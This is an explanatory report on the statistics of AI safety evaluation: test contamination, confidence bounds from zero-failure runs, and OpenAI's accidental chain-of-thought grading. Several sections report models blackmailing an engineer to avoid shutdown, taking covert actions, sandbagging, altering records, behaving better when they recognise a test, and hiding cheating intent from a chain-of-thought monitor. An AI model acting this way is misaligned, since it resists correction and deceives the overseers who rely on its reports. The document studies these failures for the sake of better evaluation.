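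Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared several methods for detecting whether a document was in a model's training data, using the same datasets and several recent models. They measured how often each method ranked a document from the training data above one from outside it. Every method scored about 0.5, no better than chance. These findings mean that outsiders can't yet replace the developer's own figures, though they don't refute the order test, which combines evidence from a whole file.

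### Practising the task without seeing the questions

A comparison can mislead even if no test item has leaked. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same computing power by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

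The researchers suspected that newer models had simply been trained more on that kind of task. They gave every model the same additional training on multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems from other sources, then repeated the tests. The gap fell to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. When they gave the extra training only to older models, those models scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it, similar to the original gap.

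Another experiment makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage in the usual format, where the tester checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. When models had to pick from a list of options, as in MMLU, the newer ones scored higher. The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models were probably better at multiple choice.

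Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, because a model that has practised school mathematics may really be better at it. They object to comparing that model with one that hasn't practised and attributing the difference to a better design. They propose training all the models on the task before comparing them. That works for a skill, but it would ruin a test of honesty, because a model could learn to behave well in the kind of situation the testers use without becoming more honest elsewhere.

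### Tests of behaviour

Population overlap, where test and training items come from the same source or procedure, is the main problem in tests of behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of it at Anthropic. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

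Anthropic's researchers responded by generating tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and training experimental models on examples of good conduct in them. About 10,000 plain examples reduced the misconduct rate in the tests from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues still call this approach risky. Training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered the measured rate but did not reduce misconduct in a separate set of automated audits.

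The researchers did better with conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. These conversations were much less like the test, in which the model has to act on its own, yet far less of this data reduced misconduct by about as much. It also gave the best overall result on an older version of the company's broader assessment. The improvement is easier to believe because the training data did not include the test situation.

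However, training on material unlike the test doesn't guarantee that the effects will carry over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that adding documents about either aligned or misaligned AI systems to a model's training improved its behaviour in chat tests by a similar amount. Neither kind made a detectable difference in agentic tests, where a model acts through software tools. A developer that used only the aligned documents and only the chat tests could easily have attributed the improvement to the documents' message. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The two studies used different models and documents, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

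### The anti-scheming study

OpenAI and Apollo Research tried more deliberately to separate training from testing in a joint study of September 2025, which they described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). A model is scheming if it secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The researchers measured this indirectly by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task.

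They wrote a short set of principles, including taking no covert actions and reporting any violations, and trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about them before acting. The training situations covered only one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules. They tested the models with 26 evaluations, which had more than 180 environments. According to OpenAI, different researchers built these independently, with different methods and for different uses. The tests ranged from programming jobs to strategic games, and also covered sabotage and sandbagging, which is deliberately performing badly in a test.

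Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests included several kinds of misconduct that were absent from training, so these results are better evidence of a general change in behaviour than a low blackmail rate would be in a model trained not to blackmail people.

The separation was still incomplete. Apollo both built training environments and led the evaluations, and the two teams shared both sets of data. All the tests also looked for covert actions, which the principles explicitly forbade. When OpenAI checked the models on conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, the rate of deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. It used a different method there, so the two falls aren't directly comparable, but it admits that it doesn't fully understand why the improvement wasn't larger.

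The improvement also weakened slightly when the researchers continued to train o4-mini on ordinary skills such as coding. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. A developer should therefore repeat such tests on the version it releases.

### When the model recognises the test

The researchers' main reservation was that the models could sometimes tell they were being tested. After the anti-scheming training, the share of samples in which o3 explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and o4-mini's share rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. The researchers then edited o3's chain of thought to see whether this reasoning affected its behavior. Covert actions became more common when they removed the reasoning about evaluation and less common when they inserted it. Apollo concluded that the models' awareness of being tested could explain part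 of the improvement.

Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in all of the 4.5% of samples where it wrote down its recognition, that would explain at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall, assuming the two figures cover similar sets of runs. The rest must come from a real change in behaviour or from recognition that never appeared in the chain of thought, and we can't tell from the published rates how much each contributed.

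Training besides the anti-scheming training also increased awareness. In a separate OpenAI training run, which aimed to improve skills and included no safety training, explicit mentions of evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6% of samples. Apollo later found an even higher rate for Astra, although on different tests.

Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity for signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, researchers found patterns that appeared when the model read a series of emails designed to lead it into blackmail. When they suppressed such patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases behaved worse. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognizing the tests had improved its results, but it was not dramatically worse without that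 recognition.

Population overlap may make a model more likely to recognize a test. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on honeypots, or on material that resembles them, can make a model more aware of being evaluated. A model that has learned to recognize contrived dilemmas and how to behave in them could pass every similar test and still behave badly in an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios. In a follow-up study on its Alignment Science Blog, researchers found agents altering records and hiding a code change in other simulated workplaces.

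### Tuning a detector on the samples that test it

A developer can overstate how well its monitor detects misconduct even if the model was never trained on anything like the test. Suppose staff adjust the monitor until it catches every deceptive run in a set of 200 transcripts, then announce that it catches 100% of deception. The monitor will probably do worse on new transcripts, because they tested it on the same ones they used to design it.

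Meta reused samples in this way when it measured overlap for Llama 3.1. For each test set, it chose the threshold for calling an item "contaminated" that gave the largest significant gap between the full score and the clean score, then reported overlap for the same items. Some thresholds will produce a larger gap than others by luck, so choosing the largest tends to exaggerate the effect. In 20 independent comparisons with no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level. Meta's risk was probably lower, because its comparisons divided the same data at different points and so were not independent.

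The error would also have tended to overstate Meta's contamination. With a safety monitor, the same practice would favour the developer. A developer can avoid this by choosing the settings on one set of samples and reporting results on another, preferably from different scenarios. Oren and colleagues kept the settings of their order test fixed across their experiments to avoid tuning them to the result.

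### What recent system cards disclose

Some developers now say more about overlap in capability tests than they did at the time of the audit. Anthropic scored 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on decontamination, the removal of test material from training data. hugobowne's *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes another check for a programming test. A Claude model compares each answer with the official solution and estimates the probability that the tested model had memorised it. This could catch some copying that word matching misses, although it relies on one model's judgment of another.

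Answers can also leak during a test. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 card after finding more unintended solutions on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds information on the web. It marked three answers wrong, which lowered one score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For another version of the test, it blocked the leaked material and reran 11 questions, and the system still got eight right. The corrections are tiny, but searching the training data alone would not have found this kind of leak.

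For tests of behaviour, the cards contain more about whether models recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic withheld the full blackmail results for Claude Haiku 4.5, despite a near-perfect score, because the model often said it was being tested. The card, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, explained that the tests were many variants of three scenarios and said of the set, "we do not trust it to be representative". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found that model spoke of being tested more than its recent models did. One of Anthropic's automated auditing tools indicated the opposite, but the company thought the tool was wrong.

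Developers less often explain how closely their safety training resembled the test. OpenAI did so in part for Astra's honeypot test. Kutasov and colleagues were more specific, stating in May 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only production models Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling its blackmail tests. They added that this training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but that the model misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

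## What a test with no failures can rule out

If a model passes every test in a set kept well apart from its training data, how reassuring the result is still depends on the number of tests. Passing all 200 of the invented office tasks, for example, could rule out only failure rates above roughly 1.5%. That limit is an upper confidence bound, which a developer can calculate exactly for any number of clean tests.

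### From zero failures to an upper bound

Let p be the model's true failure rate, and assume for now that the tests are independent and that the grader catches every failure. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The latter falls as p rises, so the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which it reaches 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

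If a model passes all 300 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on interpreting a count of zero.

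| Number of tests | No failures, one-sided 95% bound | Rule of three | No failures, top of two-sided 95% interval | One failure, one-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.37% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.16% |

Many statistical programs give a two-sided interval by default, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When there are no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. One-sided and two-sided bounds are both acceptable, but a report should state which it uses, because two developers with identical results could publish bounds that differ by almost a quarter.

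One failure raises the one-sided bound to about 4.7/n. The 5% is now the chance of seeing either no failures or one, so the equation becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05. In a run of 1,000 tests, one failure raises the bound only from 0.30% to 0.47%, a smaller difference than a press release reporting "one failure" instead of "none" would suggest.

A bound of 0.3%, from 1,000 tests without a failure, still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million conversations. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to ten failures in a million conversations, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

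The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound. The probability that this model's failure rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing.

### Why the usual error bars fail

Most error bars on AI test results are based on the standard error, which is the square root of s(1 − s)/n for a pass rate s on n questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it beside every score. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. When the score is 0% or 100%, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

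Miller, who works at Anthropic, was writing mainly about ability tests, where models get plenty of questions both right and wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) studied smaller tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the standard-error method when samples are large. The researchers simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true rates and sizes from 3 to 100 questions, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with smaller sets. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, had similar problems. It can't help when there are no failures, because every resample of 100 passes is another 100 passes.

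Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, because they consider the exact method, used in the table above, too cautious in general. The choice makes little difference when a test finds no failures. With no failures in 100 tests, the upper end of the two-sided interval is 3.7% by Wilson's method and 3.6% by both the exact method and the Bayesian method with a uniform prior (which treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand). A developer could defend reporting any of these intervals, but not one of zero width.

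### Fifty prompts are not a thousand tests

The simple bound assumes independent tests, which AI developers often don't have. They may ask a model the same question many times, or write hundreds of questions from a few templates. A model that passes or fails one version of a question is then more likely to do the same on the others.

Miller brought a standard correction for this problem, the clustered standard error, from the social sciences to language-model testing. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. When questions come in groups, he treats the groups as the units sampled. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. On results from Anthropic's models, its clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions carried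 about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. In a mathematics test with the same 250 problems in ten languages, the 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones.

These figures are effective sample sizes. The usual formula divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. When ρ is 0, a failure on one answer doesn't help predict failures on the others in its group, and when ρ is 1, either every answer in a group fails or none does.

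Suppose a developer writes 50 prompts, samples 20 answers to each and finds no failures. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the 1,000 must be divided by 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The effective sample size is then about 95, and the bound is about 3.1%, about ten times as high.

The 1,000 clean answers rule out little because they come from only 50 prompts. If a small share of all possible prompts made the model fail half the time and the rest never did, 20 answers to one of the bad prompts would almost certainly include a failure, so the developer can be confident that none of its 50 prompts is bad. But 50 clean prompts rule out only a share of bad prompts above 5.8%. If 5.8% of prompts were bad, about 2.9% of answers would be failures.

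Kaur warns that inserting the effective sample size into the exact formula is only a rough guide, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary smoothly from prompt to prompt. With the same 50 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 1.7%. This differs from the figure based on effective sample size because the correlation doesn't fully describe how failures are spread among prompts. Both figures are several times the 0.3% a developer would get by counting answers.

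The developer also can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because ρ measures whether failures tend to occur together and there are no failures to compare. On Kaur's proposed reporting form, developers give either an estimate of ρ from the run or an upper limit on it, but after a clean run they can give only the upper limit. The developer could borrow a value from an older model that did fail on the same prompts, though the new model's failures may follow a different pattern. The safe choice is to set ρ to 1 and count prompts, which gives 50 tests and a bound of 5.8%.

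Miller shows that repeating questions reduces the uncertainty caused by random variation in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty caused by the choice of questions. In his example, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, no amount of repetition reduces uncertainty more than tripling the number of questions would. A developer with a budget for 1,000 answers will therefore usually learn more about the overall failure rate from 1,000 different prompts than from 20 answers to each of 50 prompts.

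Kaur gives a real example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that four of them produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the proportion of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which would be closer to what users experience.

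Tests can also be dependent in ways other than grouping. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider software whose failures come in runs, so that one failure makes the next more likely. If every failure were followed by another failure, and every success by another success, clean tests after the first would add no evidence.

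Less extreme cases can still mislead. In their model, software with a 1% failure rate and independent failures has about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 tests. If the failures come in streaks averaging ten, the chance rises to about 36%. Clustering matters most when successive tests share something, such as a model's memory or a simulated office that a tester forgot to reset. Starting each test afresh removes much of the risk.

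### Failures that the grader misses

If the grader catches only 60% of failures, a model with a true failure rate of p has a flagged failure rate of 0.6p. After 1,000 independent tests with no flagged failures, the 0.3% bound applies to the flagged rate. The bound on all failures is therefore 0.3% divided by 0.6, or 0.5%, which is 5,000 in a million conversations.

The developer usually estimates the 60% catch rate by running the grader on transcripts known to contain failures. If the grader caught 60 out of 100, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 51%, which would raise the bound to nearly 0.6%. The known failures may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if staff planted them or found them with a similar grader.

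Dividing the bound by the catch rate works only if the grader has some chance of catching every kind of failure. A monitor that checks the chain of thought for deception may always miss deception that leaves no trace there. If so, its catch rate for that kind is zero, and the test puts no bound on how often such deception occurs, however high the monitor's average catch rate. Developers should therefore report catch rates separately for each kind of failure they can distinguish.

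### Testing the claim that a capability is absent

A developer that has a bound must still say whether it is low enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The developer sets a threshold for the rate at which the model performs a dangerous task. The burden of proof is on the developer, because the test assumes that the model's true rate is at or above the threshold, and the developer may claim a lower rate only if the results would be unlikely under that assumption.

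With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% standard, the developer needs 299 trials in which the model never performs the task. To allow one success, it needs 473 trials.

Allowing one success, with more trials to compensate, increases the test's power, which here means the chance that a safe model will pass. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold. The model has only a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a success. With 473 trials and one success allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 92%. A developer that plans too small a test may therefore be unable to support a true claim, and may be tempted to change the threshold afterwards.

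Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves for these choices. They apply their methods to published results and report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. An underpowered evaluation's conclusion may still be correct, but the evaluation had too few trials to support it.

The sequential probability ratio test is designed to need fewer trials, and *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) sets it out step by step. The tester chooses an acceptable success rate and a dangerous one, then updates a running total after each trial. The total measures how much better the dangerous rate explains the results so far than the acceptable rate does. It rises when the model succeeds and falls when the model fails. The tester stops and classes the model as dangerous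 if the total crosses an upper limit, or as acceptable if it crosses a lower one. The two limits depend only on the error rates the tester will tolerate.

For example, take an acceptable rate of 0.1%, a dangerous rate of 1% and a 5% chance of each kind of error. The test reaches the lower limit after 326 trials without a success. One success adds 254 trials, while two early successes end the test with the verdict that the rate is dangerous. For a model at the acceptable rate, the test would take roughly 400 trials on average, about a third fewer than the 628 needed for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

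The tester has to set these rules before testing starts. Someone who keeps testing until an ordinary bound looks good enough, or who reports only the first clean run after several patched failures, has a higher chance of error than the stated 5%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once. If a report gives separate 95% bounds for ten independent behaviours, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error allowance among the ten behaviours, giving each a 99.5% bound. If n tests of a behaviour produce no failures, that bound is about 5.3/n. With 1,000 tests of each behaviour, the bounds would be 0.53% instead of 0.30%.

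*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) seems to give the opposite advice, warning that strict corrections can hide real risks. It concerns studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful, which usually start by assuming that the model gives no help. Under that assumption, stricter corrections make it harder to show that there is a danger. If a study instead starts by assuming that the danger exists, stricter corrections make it harder to claim safety, so a cautious developer should want them more in that case.

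The paper also says researchers who find "no significant difference" should not treat this as evidence of safety. They should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then test whether the true effect is smaller than that. It recommends recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern.

### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, applied similar calculations to eight public suites of safety tests. They include AdvBench (520 harmful requests), HarmBench (400) and StrongREJECT (313), and the largest suite has 2,100 questions. If a model has no failures on AdvBench, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174 prompts. For the largest suite, the bound is 0.14%, or one in 701.

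Whether such a result is useful depends on how common the harm would be in an unsafe model. If the harm occurred on 1% of prompts, the model would have only a 0.5% chance of passing AdvBench with no failures. At 0.1%, that chance rises to 59.4%, and even on the largest suite it is 12.2%. Kaur calculates that reducing it below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts at this rate, or nearly 30,000 if the harm occurred once in 10,000 prompts.

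Kaur also asks how much a result with no failures should change someone's mind about whether a model is risky or acceptably safe, if the safer model fails half as often. If the risky model's failure rate is 1%, a clean result on AdvBench is about 14 times as likely from the safer model, which is strong evidence. If the rate is 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. At the 1% rate, even a result with one failure would be nearly seven times as likely from the safer model, because the risky model would be expected to fail about five times. Readers who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether therefore overlook useful evidence about common failures.

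How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator initially thinks the two models equally likely, and regards releasing the risky one as 100 times worse than needlessly delaying the safer one. Kaur calculates that a test with no failures would need 915 prompts if the risky model's failure rate were 1%, 9,204 if it were 0.1% and 92,097 if it were 0.01%. A developer could explain its sample size this way, and readers could then dispute its stated view of how bad each error is instead of guessing at it.

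"Audit" is too strong a word for the comparison of suites, because Kaur's power calculations use only the size of each suite and assume failure rates based on published estimates. Two of the suites don't measure harmful output. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. Kaur acknowledges all this and says the figures don't rank the suites by quality. The figures show what tests of those sizes could establish if the prompts were independent, but many of the prompts aren't.

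The evidence on disclosure is more direct, although Kaur calls it preliminary. Across nine reports from AI developers, only one result came with the exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests. None of the reports gave the information about dependence between tests that readers would need to interpret the result. Developers already have these figures, so publishing them would take little effort.

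### Untested situations and stronger elicitation

A statistical bound applies only to one model, set up in one way and given one kind of test. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. In their view, if a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, testers can predict its score on other questions from the same set. But real tasks don't come from that set, and a determined user may find a method the testers didn't try. Barnett and Thiergart add that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have seen the best a model can do. A model that lacks one part of a dangerous skill might also learn it from material in the prompt.

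Their objection is correct as far as the statistics go. Running the same weak procedure 10,000 times instead of 1,000 gives a tighter bound on how often that procedure finds failures, but no information about a stronger procedure. Kaur makes the same point about test material. A model could pass every benchmark prompt and still fail on almost everything users ask, unless there is reason to think the prompts resemble what users ask. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But those queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

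A report should at least state the population that its bound covers. A claim such as "the failure rate is below 0.3% on coding requests like those our staff made in August" is narrower than "the model is safe", but readers can check whether it fits their own use. The report should also mention any overlap between that population and the training data, since a model may do better on the kinds of situations it was trained on.

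Stating the population also lets readers allow for what the tests left out. Suppose the tests represent 99% of what users do and give a bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, but nobody has tested the remaining 1%. In the worst case the model fails every time there, and the overall bound becomes about 1.3%. Most of that figure comes from the untested 1%, so further tests of ordinary use would hardly reduce it. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski find that when a model has to work across several environments, the number of tests needed for a guarantee covering all of them depends on a measure of how far the environments differ.

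Ruling out failures under stronger elicitation needs a separate argument. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how models will score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment setting. To produce this bound, the developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a similar task, tries to elicit the model's best performance and then extrapolates to the real setting. Statistics help with the measurement, but the developer has to defend the similarity of the task and the quality of the elicitation on other grounds.

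That defence is easier to make for less capable models. In a template for arguing that a system is incapable of serious harm, UK AISI judges such an argument good enough for systems with low capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. The margin for imperfect elicitation is wide when a model can't do even the easy parts of a task, and shrinks to almost nothing when the model is just below the threshold.

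Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can in principle address misuse of current models, provided the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers might have this advantage if they can use a version without safety training or train the model further, but they would lose much of it if someone stole the model. Barnett and Thiergart see no such solution for a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

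### Using other evidence

A Bayesian bound can include any good evidence a developer had before the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) shows how much difference this can make. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The ordinary method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe.

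Zhao and colleagues instead let the assessor start with a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, so the method uses the one least favourable to the car. Even so, the requirement falls to 69 million miles. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, well above the ordinary figure.

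The same method works for a model's failure rate. A developer that was 90% sure before testing that the rate was no more than 0.01% would need 76 clean tests to be 95% sure that it was below 1%. A developer that was 10% sure would need 517. The ordinary method requires 299.

In the first case, the tests only have to raise confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of the assurance comes from the prior belief. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could rest on relatively simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately from the machine learning. Well-tested access controls around a language model might provide a similar basis for a few kinds of harm. For a trait such as honesty, the developer would mostly be relying on its own opinion. A Bayesian bound is still useful there if the report states the prior and shows the result under a more sceptical one.

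Developers can also test more heavily where they expect failures. Suppose 1% of conversations are of a risky kind. A random sample of 1,000 conversations will include only about ten of these, too few to learn much. If the developer runs 1,000 independent tests of the risky kind and finds no failures, the bound for that kind is 0.3%, so those conversations would account for at most 30 failures in every million conversations overall. But these tests don't cover the other 99%, and if the developer has tested those only 1,000 times without a failure, the overall bound is still about 0.3%. Targeted testing produces a much lower overall figure only if there is a separate reason to believe that ordinary conversations are safe.

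The choice of targets can also bias the result. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that testers often examine only 10 to 50 cases and use what they have already seen to decide which to examine next and when to stop. This is practical, but it violates the assumptions behind ordinary bounds. Testers who want to decide when to stop as they go need methods with anytime-valid guarantees, which hold whenever the tester stops.

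Using skilled attackers can also yield more evidence from each test. In Kaur's illustration, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is safe, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the risky rate is 0.1%. The campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert tried a hundred prompts, because each attempt built on the last. If the expert would succeed against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, a failed campaign would be only 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe.

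To estimate these rates, the developer needs to run the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. If the experts can't bring out the capability in that model, their failure with the new model means little. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them. However, a new model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms may be harder to expose than the control was.

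For the rarest harms, enlarging an ordinary benchmark eventually stops being worthwhile. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most a developer could reasonably run. Even with no failures in 100,000 prompts, the odds in favour of the safer model would not double if the risky rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare, because the true rates are largely unknown. Kaur recommends that a developer who suspects a harm is that rare say plainly that clean results can't settle the matter and identify the other evidence it is relying on.

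## OpenAI's report on accidentally graded reasoning

When a developer looks for a harmful effect and finds none, as when its model passes every test, the effect may still exist but be too small or too rare for its measurements to detect. This limitation applies to *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, which OpenAI published in May 2026. The report disclosed that the company had accidentally graded the chain of thought (CoT) of some recent models during reinforcement learning (RL), and gave evidence that this had probably done little harm. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the damage an untrustworthy AI system could do, read an early draft and published a review of that evidence.

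### How graders came to see the reasoning

Some of OpenAI's graders are language models that read the record of each attempt at a task (a trajectory) and give it a score that helps determine the reward. In some training runs, the graders could also read the chain of thought of the model they were scoring. OpenAI discovered this when it scanned earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect such exposure automatically.

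Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* names two of the affected models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reported that graders exposed to the chain of thought had scored 1.5% of trajectories. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

Showing a grader the model's chain of thought matters because reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning in a high-scoring attempt as well as the behaviour. If something in the reasoning lowers the score, the model can raise its score by leaving it out, without changing its behaviour. This can happen even if nobody told the grader to judge the reasoning. In experiments published in March 2025, OpenAI found that a monitor reading the chain of thought was very good at catching a model that cheated on coding tasks.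 When the researchers penalised the model for thoughts that revealed the cheating, it learned to hide its intent and often kept cheating.

In April 2026, a month before it disclosed the accidental grading, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to avoid "strong optimization pressure directly" on chains of thought. Redwood Research had praised the company for "seemingly succeeding" at this, partly because the older model o3 seemed to describe its intent to misbehave quite readily. OpenAI found the mistake only by scanning its training runs, which nobody outside the company could have done.

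OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. It stated the main limitation of this conclusion at the start of the report, which is that it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Most of Redwood's review is about what those effects might be and how large they could get before OpenAI's measurements would have detected them.

### Graders with and without access

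OpenAI first checked whether seeing the chain of thought had changed the graders' scores. If it hadn't, the exposure would not have rewarded the model for writing its thoughts differently. OpenAI compared a grader that could see the chain of thought with one that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.

It is sensible to compare against reworded prompts, because a language model's scores can shift with even slight changes to its instructions, but this limits how small an effect the comparison can detect. Redwood suggests that two graders without access to the chain of thought might disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts alone. If so, the comparison could not rule out that seeing the chain of thought changed 1% of scores. The 3% is Redwood's guess, not a figure from OpenAI.

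Suppose each pair of graders scores the same 1,000 trajectories. Two pairs without access to the chain of thought disagree on 25 and 35 of them, and a grader with access disagrees with a grader without it on 33. That looks like ordinary variation between prompts, even if the chain of thought caused ten of the 33 disagreements. Scoring a million trajectories would measure each pair's rate of disagreement more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much came from the prompt wording and how much from the chain of thought. This makes the problem harder than that of a clean test result, where a larger sample lowers the bound.

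OpenAI's finding therefore means the effect was below some limit, perhaps around 1% of scores. Redwood thinks that even if an effect of 1% is ruled out, there is still a notable chance of an effect around 0.1%.

The review also suggests a more informative statistic. OpenAI could score trajectories with several prompts for each kind of grader, calculate the average difference between the two kinds' scores, and divide it by the standard deviation of the reward over the course of training. Averaging over prompts would remove much of the variation due to wording, and the division would show how much the chain of thought affected the reward compared with everything else. Even this statistic could miss a large effect on a very small group of trajectories, because the effect would barely change the average.

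### The monitorability score

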